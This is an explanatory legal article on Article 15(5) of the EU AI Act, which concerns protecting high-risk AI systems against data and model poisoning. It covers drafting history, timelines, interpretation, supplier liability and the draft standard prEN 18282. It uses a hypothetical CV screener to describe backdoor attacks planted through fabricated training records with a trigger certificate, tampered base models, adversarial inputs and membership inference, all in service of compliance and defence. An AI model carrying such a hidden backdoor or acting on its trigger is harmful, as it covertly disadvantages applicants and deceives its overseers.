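# Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act: protecting high-risk AI systems against data and model poisoning

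## What does Article 15(5) say, and where did its wording come from?

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few practices, leaves most AI systems largely unregulated, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. Annex I lists the relevant product laws. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III lists those uses, such as hiring. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the system or has it developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

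Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The attacks listed in its fifth paragraph include data poisoning, which means manipulating a model's training data to change how the model behaves.

Suppose a company sells CV-screening software to employers. Its engineers downloaded a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process and produce language. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on ten million records of past job applications and their outcomes. The finished system scores each new CV. The system is high-risk because hiring is an Annex III use. The company is its provider, even though other people built the underlying model.

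### The text

Article 15(5) has three sentences, which the Dresden data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces from the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The first sets out the basic duty that high-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting a vulnerability in the system. This duty covers attacks that aren't specific to AI, such as stealing an administrator's password and lowering certain applicants' scores, as well as poisoning. Lawyers dispute how much resilience is enough and who counts as an unauthorised third party.

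Article 15(5) then sets a proportionality rule that the technical solutions protecting a high-risk system's cybersecurity must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider can therefore do less where an attack is unlikely or would do little damage, but the sentence contains no threshold or test for deciding when that is so.

The last sentence, written with machine learning in mind, requires the provider's solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities to include, "where appropriate", measures against a list of named threats.

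Data poisoning is the first attack listed. Anyone who can get false records into the company's ten million, perhaps by sending fabricated applications to its clients or altering entries at a data supplier, can corrupt what the model learns. The effect may be crude, such as low scores for graduates of one university. It may also be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If the attacker's fabricated applications all mention an obscure certificate and all end in a job offer, the model may favour any CV that mentions the certificate and score every other CV normally, so that ordinary testing finds nothing unusual.

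The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. In this case the company's own records are clean, but somebody tampered with the language model before the engineers downloaded it, and the planted behaviour may survive the fine-tuning. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more broadly, for any tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or with updates to those weights. A paper on model poisoning may therefore concern an attack that the Act's definition does not cover.

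An adversarial example changes the model's output without changing the model. For example, an applicant might raise their score by adding a line of white text on a white background, or a string of odd words found by trial and error. The Act also calls this "model evasion".

In a confidentiality attack, the attacker tries to extract information about the model or its training data. An outsider who queries the CV screener many times might work out whether a particular person's application was among the ten million records. This technique is called membership inference.

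The list ends with model flaws, which the Act does not define. Unlike the other items, which are things an attacker does, a flaw is a property of the model.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that unintended changes in a model's outputs can come from adversarial or non-adversarial factors that affect the model, its input data or its training data. Article 15(5) covers the adversarial factors. A corrupted sensor or a clerk's typing errors would fall under Article 15(4), which deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies.

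The measures are to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the listed threats. The Act defines none of these verbs, but most have a fairly natural reading for poisoning. The company prevents poisoning by restricting who can write to its store of application records and by checking where its base model came from. It detects poisoning by searching the records and the trained model for signs of tampering. Responding might mean taking the screener offline when such signs are found, and resolving might mean retraining from a clean copy. "Control for" is harder to interpret. Statisticians use the phrase to mean allowing for a factor they cannot remove, and on that reading it would cover training methods that limit the harm from bad records nobody has found.

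### The stated purpose

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the binding articles without creating duties of their own. Recital 76 explains Article 15(5), and its full text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act. The recital's stated aim is to keep AI systems resilient against malicious third parties who try to alter the systems' use, behaviour or performance, or "compromise their security properties". It says attackers can target assets specific to AI, such as training data (for example, through data poisoning) or trained models (through adversarial attacks or membership inference). They can also exploit weaknesses in the system's other digital assets or in the underlying computing infrastructure. The recital says providers should take suitable measures, "such as security controls", and take the infrastructure into account where appropriate.

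For the CV company, then, restricting access to the database matters as well as checking the records in it. The recital describes the attackers as "malicious", while the article describes them as "unauthorised", and only the article mentions model poisoning.

### From guidelines to a bill

The idea behind Article 15(5) is older than the Act. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under technical robustness, the guidelines called for protection against attacks on the data (such as data poisoning), on the model (such as model leakage, a loss of confidentiality) and on the underlying software and hardware. In February 2020 the Commission's White Paper on AI suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses, including resilience against overt attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms,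 but it did not list specific types of attack.

The European Commission's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), introduced the list of vulnerabilities in what was then Article 15(4) and is now Article 15(5). The provision already had its present structure: a duty of resilience, a rule of proportionality and the list. The list covered data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and its only verbs were "prevent" and "control for". It omitted model leakage, which the experts had named two years earlier.

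A bill of this kind goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Within the Parliament, the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) took a leading part on this article. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's text, was Eva Maydell of Bulgaria. Her first draft opinion, circulated in March 2022, kept the Commission's list of attacks but changed "shall include" to "may include", which would have made the listed protections optional (European Parliament, 2022). The draft gives reasons for several of its other changes to Article 15, but none for this one.

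Three months later, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), dated 14 June, instead kept "shall" and rewrote the list. As far as the published drafts show, this opinion was the first to include model poisoning, model evasion, confidentiality attacks and the verbs "detect", "respond to" and "resolve". It prints the Commission's wording beside each amendment.

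| Clause | Commission, 2021 | Industry committee, June 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker tries to alter | use or performance | use, behaviour, outputs or performance | use, outputs or performance |
| Proportionality | appropriate to circumstances and risks | not amended | as in 2021 |
| Force of the list | "shall include, where appropriate" | as in 2021 | as in 2021 |
| Verbs | prevent, control for | prevent, detect, respond to, resolve, control for | as the committee had it |
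| Training data | data poisoning | data poisoning | data poisoning |
| Pre-trained components | absent | model poisoning | model poisoning |
| Deceptive inputs | adversarial examples | adversarial examples or model evasion | as the committee had it |
| Extraction of information | absent | confidentiality attacks | confidentiality attacks |
| Model flaws | included | included | included |
| Closing qualifier | none | "which could lead to harmful decision-making" | none |

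The committee printed no reason beside the amendment, but this means little because it printed none beside its other amendments to Article 15 either. The closest thing to an explanation is in Maydell's general introduction, which describes high standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as key to safe AI systems that protect fundamental rights, and calls for a practical approach to reaching them. The committee was also already thinking about components made by others, since the March draft proposed rules for companies that build high-risk products on other companies' general-purpose AI systems. That concern may have motivated the amendment, but this is a guess, because no document connects those rules with model poisoning.

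The motive for the change is less clear than its effect. The Commission's list covered attacks on the CV company's ten million records but not on the model it downloaded. A tampered base model would have been covered only by the general duty of resilience or, on a generous reading, as a model flaw. Since 2022 the list has covered it by name. The new verbs also matter, because detecting, responding to and resolving attacks presupposes that some get through, whereas a provider who only has to prevent and control for attacks can concentrate on the time before release.

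### What survived the negotiations

The full European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments to the bill on 14 June 2023, a year after the committee's opinion. The Council had settled its own position in December 2022. Negotiators from the two institutions and the Commission then worked out a common text. The law firm Schoenherr published a late draft of that text, *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), which marks the origin of most of its clauses. The resilience duty and the list of attacks are marked as coming from the Parliament's mandate, and the proportionality sentence as coming from the Commission. No part of the paragraph is credited to the Council, so on this evidence the Council accepted the Parliament's additions without supplying wording of its own.

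By then, the text no longer contained several of the industry committee's other ideas. It did not list "behaviour" among the things an attacker might alter, though recital 76 still does. This probably matters little, because an attacker plants a backdoor in order to change outputs later, and the duty covers attempts. The qualifier about harmful decision-making was also gone, and its removal if anything widens the list.

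A third deletion bears more directly on poisoning. The Commission had proposed a separate rule for systems that go on learning after release, to address feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs return as its training material. The committee wanted to add "malicious manipulation of inputs used in learning during operation" to that rule, which would have covered poisoning of a live system. For example, if the CV screener retrained itself every month on the applications it had just processed, an attacker could poison it by applying for jobs. The January 2024 text includes the feedback rule but not the committee's words. Such an attack can still count as data poisoning under the general list, but the Act has no clause written specifically for it.

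The committee also wanted to include security patches for the lifetime of the product in what became recital 76, but the final recital does not mention them. It also uses "membership inference" where the committee had written "confidentiality attacks".

Another change affects how anyone could check compliance. Maydell's March draft proposed a European benchmarking authority to develop ways to measure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. By June the committee had cut this to guidance on measuring accuracy and robustness, and gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a looser role on emerging security problems. The provision became Article 15(2), which moved the paragraph on attackers from fourth place to fifth. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics".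 It doesn't name cybersecurity, although the duty in Article 15(1) does.

Between January 2024 and publication on 12 July 2024, the attacker paragraph changed only in style. For example, "resilient as regards to attempts" became "resilient against attempts", and "the model" became "the AI model".

### When the duty applies

Article 15(5) does not yet bind anyone. It was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. According to its Official Journal text, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered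 into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

The new date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including the CV screener, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The Omnibus makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act, and none changes the wording of Article 15.

The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This is judged by type and model rather than by individual copy, so if the CV company lawfully sells a single copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the system to new customers for years without meeting Article 15(5), as long as the design stays the same. Switching to a different base model would very likely end this exemption. It is less clear whether retraining the existing model on another year of applications would also end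 it, which matters for poisoning because each retraining gives an attacker a new chance to insert bad records. If a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers (the organisations that use it) must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot with an AI safety component should therefore end up with comparable protection against poisoning, but those requirements have not been written yet. The rules could also change for products that remain in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission is to specify where sectoral law that protects people at least as well may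 apply instead of Articles 9 to 15.

A provider whose system does not meet Article 15(5) breaches its general obligation to place only compliant systems on the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the SME category. If the CV company is an SME with a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined up to €600,000. A large software group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for the same defect.

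## How much protection does the law demand, and against whom?

Whether a provider risks such a fine depends on questions that the wording of Article 15(5) leaves open. No court has answered them, because the duty does not apply yet. The two most helpful works are the legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Centre's report sets out guiding principles for meeting the cybersecurity requirement, but it interprets the 2021 bill, whose shorter list of attacks did not include model poisoning.

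### How strong is the duty?

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the later paragraphs use different wording. Article 15(4), on errors and faults, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient", with technical solutions "appropriate" to the circumstances and the risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that this difference suggests the Act demands less of cybersecurity than of robustness. On this reading, "as possible" requires the provider to achieve the most resilience anyone can, while "appropriate" requires only protection proportionate to the risk.

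Oddly, the stricter duty applies when a clerk mistypes an application record, but the weaker one applies when a fraudster plants the identical record, even though the fraudster can choose the record that does the most damage. Cost might explain this, because a defender can always do more against an opponent who adapts, so a duty to be as secure as possible would have no obvious limit.

But the two phrases set different standards, and neither is always the stricter. In an invented example, a backdoor works 60% of the time against the unprotected CV screener, an expensive defence would cut this to 5%, and a cheap one to 15%. "As resilient as possible" points to the expensive defence, but the cheap one may be appropriate if recruiters read every shortlisted CV themselves. If the best known defence only cut the rate to 40%, a screener with that defence would be as resilient as possible, but might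 still fall short of what is appropriate for software that helps decide who gets a job.

The Joint Research Centre seems to accept that the required level of protection has a minimum that does not drop when the available defences are poor. It warns that compliance with the cybersecurity requirement may not be feasible for some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies, and this warning makes sense only if there is such a minimum.

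Article 8 helps set the level of protection required, because compliance takes account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider therefore need not adopt a poisoning defence that appeared in a research paper last month, but it can't rely indefinitely on what was normal when it designed the product.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable", but it requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or better information can reasonably reduce.

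That phrase removes much of the leeway that "appropriate" seemed to allow. A backdoor that keeps certain people out of jobs threatens fundamental rights as well as security, so Article 9 applies to it alongside Article 15(5). The argument for a weaker duty is reasonable if Article 15 is read on its own, but much less convincing when the Act is read as a whole.

### The whole system or its parts?

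The Joint Research Centre starts from the principle that the finished system must meet the requirement, rather than each part. A model is an essential part, but it isn't an AI system by itself. The centre accepts that methods for securing models have limits, and says a system may still comply if measures outside the model mitigate the risks effectively. For example, the CV company may be unable to rule out a backdoor in its language model, but it can compare the model's scores with those of a crude checklist and send large disagreements to a recruiter.

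Poisoning, however, acts on data and models, and testing the finished product is a poor way to find a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* argues for assessing each component, since a system's parts can fail in different ways. The argument is strong for poisoning, because any signs of tampering lie in the origin of particular records, the history of a downloaded file or the model's weights. Assessing each component also shows the provider which one provides the protection. If only the checklist prevents a backdoor from affecting the shortlist, an engineer who later removes the checklist to speed up the software also removes the protection.

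But a system can be insecure even if every part tests well. The base model and the ten million records may both be clean while the software that collects new records for retraining accepts anything. The two approaches are compatible if component tests serve as evidence and the system as a whole must still comply. The centre's own method, a security risk assessment that takes account of the system's design, leads a provider to examine the components anyway.

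### What counts as AI-specific?

The list of named attacks concerns "AI specific vulnerabilities", another term the Act does not define. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* proposes that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model is replaced with a non-AI one.

The test works well in easy cases. If the CV company replaced its model with a hand-written rule, say two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, fabricated past applications would have no effect, because the rule doesn't learn from them. The vulnerability to data poisoning is therefore AI-specific. A stolen administrator's password would work just as well against the rule, so that vulnerability is not AI-specific.

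Other cases depend on how one describes the vulnerability. Attackers also tamper with ordinary software libraries, so a company that never checks where its files come from is exposed whether or not those files contain a model. Removing the model removes only a narrower weakness, which is that nobody can read planted behaviour in the weights the way a programmer reads source code. The result also depends on what replaces the model. Some lenders score applicants with a simple statistical formula fitted to past loans. If such a formula counts as non-AI, data poisoning fails the test, because false records corrupt the formula too. But the Act lists data poisoning by name, so the replacement should be something that doesn't learn from data.

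A vulnerability that fails the test still falls under the general duty of resilience. The label only determines whether the provider must also consider measures against the threats that the Act names.

"Model poisoning" raises a similar problem of fit, because the Act's meaning, limited to pre-trained components "used in training", is narrower than the researchers'. Three situations fall into the gap:

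- An intruder edits the CV screener's weights after the company has finished training. The target is neither the training data nor a component used in training.
- Several employers train a shared model together, each sending in updates computed on its own records, and one of them sends false updates. Researchers would call this model poisoning without hesitation, but an update is not obviously a pre-trained component.
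- The company skips fine-tuning and simply gives a downloaded model written instructions for scoring CVs. If somebody tampered with that model, the harm is the same as before, but the company did no training in which it could have "used" the component.

The general duty covers all three if an outsider is responsible. They may also count as "model flaws", a term that *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* criticises as vague and reads as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading is somewhat circular, because the flaws are supposed to help explain what AI-specific vulnerabilities are. It usefully keeps ordinary defects, such as plain inaccuracy, out of a paragraph about attackers. But it is also very wide, because every large model errs on some input that a patient attacker could find, so the duty has to be limited mainly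 by the words "where appropriate".

### Who is an unauthorised third party?

The general duty concerns "attempts by unauthorised third parties", but the Act defines neither "unauthorised" nor "third party". Four cases show what the phrase covers.

The first is a stranger who plants data on the web. Suppose the CV company adds career pages from public websites to its training material, and someone fills a website with invented careers to skew the scores. That person is plainly a third party. They are also "unauthorised", even though they had every right to publish on their own site and never broke into anything, because the word must mean that nobody authorised them to alter how the system behaves. If it meant "without permission to access the system", it would exclude this attack, along with most data poisoning and nearly all adversarial examples, which arrive as ordinary inputs from people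 invited to send them. That reading can't be right, because Article 15(5) lists both kinds of attack. The paragraph covers only attempts to alter the system, so a satirist whose made-up careers end up in the training data by accident is not an attacker.

An outsider who replaces a model file on a hosting site is clearly an unauthorised third party. A developer who plants a backdoor in its own model is harder to classify, since developers may do as they like with their own models. On the reading of "unauthorised" just given, the developer is also an unauthorised third party, because Article 25 calls a supplier a "third party" and the CV company never agreed to hidden behaviour in its product.

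The dishonest employee is the hardest of the four cases. A data engineer who changes hiring records for a bribe works for the provider and has permission to edit the database, and a company's staff are not ordinarily considered third parties to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly excludes people authorised to process data under the organisation's direct authority from its definition of a third party. One can argue that an engineer who takes bribes has stepped outside that authority, and the person paying the bribe is an outsider in any case. The general duty in Article 15(5) may well not cover an engineer who acts alone out of spite.

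The provider would still have to protect against that engineer under Article 15(1), which requires appropriate cybersecurity without specifying the attacker, and under Article 9 if the risk is foreseeable. The gap is even narrower in practice, because an outsider who steals the engineer's password can do everything the engineer can, and Article 15(5) certainly covers the outsider. Requiring a second person to approve bulk changes to the records protects against both.

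A careless data supplier is a third party but does not attempt to alter the system. Suppose a broker sells the company 200,000 records in which a faulty script has swapped "hired" and "rejected". Like a clerk's typing errors, this mistake falls under Article 15(4), which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Article 10 also applies, since it requires training data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". If the broker was careless about security and an attacker swapped the labels, the case falls under Article 15(5). The company may never learn which happened, so it would be sensible to design its checks for the attacker, who has a reason to hide the damage.

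### Who answers for a base model poisoned upstream?

If somebody planted a backdoor in the language model before the CV company downloaded it, the company is still answerable to the authorities for the result, because it is the provider of the high-risk system. The Act contains no defence that another firm built the faulty part, although authorities weigh the company's degree of responsibility when they set a fine.

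The company doesn't know how the model was made. Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring the provider and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on the Commission's information site, marks the paragraph as amended and lists an "AI model" among the things supplied, so base models are clearly included. The related recital, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, also mentions parties that help with training, retraining and testing. For poisoning, a useful agreement would cover where the training data came from, which backdoor tests the developer ran, and how quickly the developer will warn customers if it discovers tampering. It would also include a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

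The 2024 text of Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the need for an agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Read literally, this requires the developer of a free language model to have an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it. It is hard to see how that would work with thousands of downloaders, who may never contact the developer. Suppliers also have little to fear if they don't comply, because the 2024 list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum fine leaves out Article 25.

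The Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) makes the related point in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act lays down. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the actors into foundation-model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and divides duties among them partly by control and foreseeability. The CV company is both fine-tuner and integrator. It controls which model it picks and what it adds, but only the original developer controlled the pre-training data, which an attacker may have poisoned.

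Article 55 places a security duty directly on some of those developers, the providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this class. Providers must test their models, including adversarially, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures for cybersecurity and against misuse, while the Act itself gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents.

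Article 55 gives the CV company only limited help. Many models small enough for an ordinary firm to fine-tune fall below the threshold, so Article 55 imposes no duty on their developers. Above the threshold, the duty concerns large-scale harm, and the recital that explains it focuses on leaks, theft and the circumvention of safeguards. A backdoor that favours one obscure certificate in job applications is hardly a systemic risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* also notes that Article 55 requires cybersecurity but does not mention robustness, so it covers a developer's accidental data errors even less. A developer can therefore comply with Article 55 and still supply a model that leaves its customer in breach of Article 15(5).

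### Must the measures be organisational too?

Article 15(5) mentions only "technical solutions", whereas Article 15(4) calls for "technical and organisational measures". On a strict reading, the CV company would have to scan its records for planted data but would not have to train its staff, vet its suppliers or decide in advance who takes the screener offline.

The strict reading fits badly with the rest of Article 15(5). Software can help detect poisoning, but responding to it and resolving it involve human decisions. The general duty also concerns the outcome. A system that anyone can corrupt because no one reviews changes to its data is not resilient, however good its scanner is. The Joint Research Centre likewise calls for a continuous approach that combines established cybersecurity practices and procedures with AI-specific controls.

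Other articles of the Act require organisational measures, even though Article 15(5) does not mention them. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, broke Articles 9 to 15 down into 87 requirements, and four raters with AI backgrounds classified each one. Only a minority directly addressed sources of risk specific to AI, while most imposed organisational processes or documentation. The raters were engineers and researchers, so the count is weak evidence of how a court would read any one clause. Still, a provider that meets the other articles will already have many of these measures in place. Article 99, on penalties, also requires authorities to consider a firm's organisational measures when they set a fine.

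### The Commission's missing guidelines

Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to clear up questions like these by writing guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, with particular attention to the needs of smaller firms. It sets no deadline for the guidelines on Article 15. The Digital Omnibus set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits together with EU product-safety laws.

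By early December 2026 the Commission appears to have published no guidelines on these requirements. In September 2025 its AI Office told member states that it would separate guidance on which systems are high-risk from guidance on what their providers must do, according to *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission published a draft of the guidance on classification on 19 May 2026, but the draft does not address compliance with the substantive requirements, as the newsletter datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) described guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities and on substantial modification as still in development.

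In guidelines on Article 15, the Commission could clarify whether a dishonest employee is a third party, or what duties a developer of free models has to the firms that download them. The guidelines would not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which makes the final decision on what the Act means. Article 96 also requires the Commission to take account of the harmonised standards, and the one for Article 15(5) is still a draft.

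## How can a provider prove compliance, and what does the draft standard ask for?

The Act lets providers of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The CV company compares its screener with the requirements, writes the technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outside body has to examine the screener before it goes on sale. But a national market surveillance authority may ask questions later, and the company must then show that its protection against poisoning was "appropriate". That is much easier to do by pointing to a recognised list of requirements than by arguing from the word alone.

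### What a harmonised standard does

Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a letter of February 2026. The Commission requests a standard, and a recognised standards body writes it. The Commission then reviews the result and, if the review is favourable, cites the standard in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming that its system complies. Following a standard before it is cited does not give the provider this presumption.

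Under Article 40(1), the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement. The European Commission repeated this limit when it drafted its request for the AI standards. The presumption can also be rebutted. Article 79 of the Act lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the possible causes of a system's non-compliance, and member states or the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited.

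Following a standard is voluntary, and the European Ombudsman says companies "can use" harmonised standards to demonstrate compliance. The CV company could design its own defences and explain in its documentation why they are good enough. But Article 8 ties compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a published standard is good evidence of what that is. A company that doesn't follow the standard should expect to be asked why. For some biometric systems, a provider that hasn't applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them must also pay for an outside assessment.

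One AI Act standard already has this status. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, so a company that follows it gains no presumption that its screener resists poisoning.

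### A late standard

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. JTC 21 missed its first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025 under a revised request. Work on the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, began only on 2 October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN.

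In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards. The Commission lists the main problems as the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope.

On 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. A European Standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, and then a formal vote on the revised text. The package allows publication straight after a favourable enquiry. It also handed the most delayed drafts to small groups of selected experts. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that leaders of several of the projects objected and asked for the consensus process back.

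Skipping the formal vote means that national bodies can't reject the changed text if the drafters revise a requirement in response to comments from the enquiry. A small change of wording could decide whether a system passes a poisoning test.

prEN 18282 went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its target date of 27 August 2025. The national members of CEN and CENELEC ran the consultation, in Lithuania from 15 May to 14 July. DIN (2026) took comments in Germany until 15 July. As of early December 2026, no result appears to be public. The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, which would leave less than eleven months for review and citation before the duty reaches hiring systems.

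If the standard fails the European Commission's review, the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate.

### Who writes it

JTC 21 doesn't publish its agendas, minutes or membership. Even on the committee's internal platform, the European Commission found only which national body had appointed each expert, not the experts' employers or clients.

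Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the Commission should impose the disclosure rules it uses for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules would exclude people who work for AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs. It also pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That is some evidence that industry doesn't dominate, but it doesn't show who does the drafting, and the Commission has no official statistics.

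In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads this as covering standards only after they are cited, and says that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not ruled on whether minutes or lists of participants must be disclosed.

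The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but should use the means it has to push the standards bodies towards more openness. She published the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have replied yet.

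For now, the CV company can buy the full draft from DIN for €149.80 or more, but it cannot find out who argued for a particular poisoning test or whose products that test suits.

### The draft, step by step

CEN and CENELEC offer a free extract of the draft containing the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. It ends partway through clause 3, so it gives only the headings and page numbers of clauses 5 to 12, which hold the requirements. The headings show the order of work fairly clearly. The examples below apply them to the CV screener and are not taken from the draft.

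Clause 5 sets out a cybersecurity framework and the outcomes it requires. Under clause 6, the provider determines the relevant circumstances, including where the system operates and which assets need protection. A mandatory annex lists AI-specific assets. The CV company would presumably record its ten million applications, the downloaded language model, the fine-tuned weights, and the fact that employers' staff can upload new records.

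Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities and clause 8 covers threats. One vulnerability would be the company accepting clients' records without checking them, and the matching threat would be a candidate who gets false records into a client's upload. Clause 9 covers how to derive risks from these pairs, determine which are relevant, decide whether to accept them, and link them to the risk controls for the whole system. The results feed into the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act already requires, not a separate one.

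Clause 10 covers measures, clause 11 covers testing and clause 12 covers documentation. The documentation includes each earlier step and the instructions for use, so an authority should be able to trace a defence back to the risk that justified it. Clause 11 also has a heading for life cycle triggers, which presumably determine when a provider must test again. Retraining the screener on another year of applications would be an obvious trigger.

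Clause 10 has a separate subclause for each attack in Article 15(5), and each subclause uses the Act's five verbs as subheadings. Clause 10.1 covers data poisoning and clause 10.2 covers model poisoning.

| Verb | Clauses | Data poisoning: a possible measure | Model poisoning: a possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10.1.1, 10.2.1 | accept uploads only from verified client accounts | download the base model only from its developer and compare the checksum |
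| Detect | 10.1.2, 10.2.2 | look for clusters of near-identical applications with the same outcome | compare the model's scores with those of an earlier version |
| Respond | 10.1.3, 10.2.3 | quarantine one client's records and stop retraining | return to the last trusted version and warn employers |
| Resolve | 10.1.4, 10.2.4 | delete the false records and retrain | replace the base model and repeat the fine-tuning |
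| Control | 10.1.5, 10.2.5 | cap the share of records from any one client | send unusual scores to a recruiter |

CEN and CENELEC define a control as a measure to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of attacks over time, which shows how they read the Act's unclear phrase "control for". The heading of 10.2.5 also includes "Impact limitation". Controls, like all other measures in the draft, can be technical or organisational. This supports the view that a provider needs procedures as well as software, although the annex on organisational controls is only a recommendation.

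### Wider definitions of poisoning

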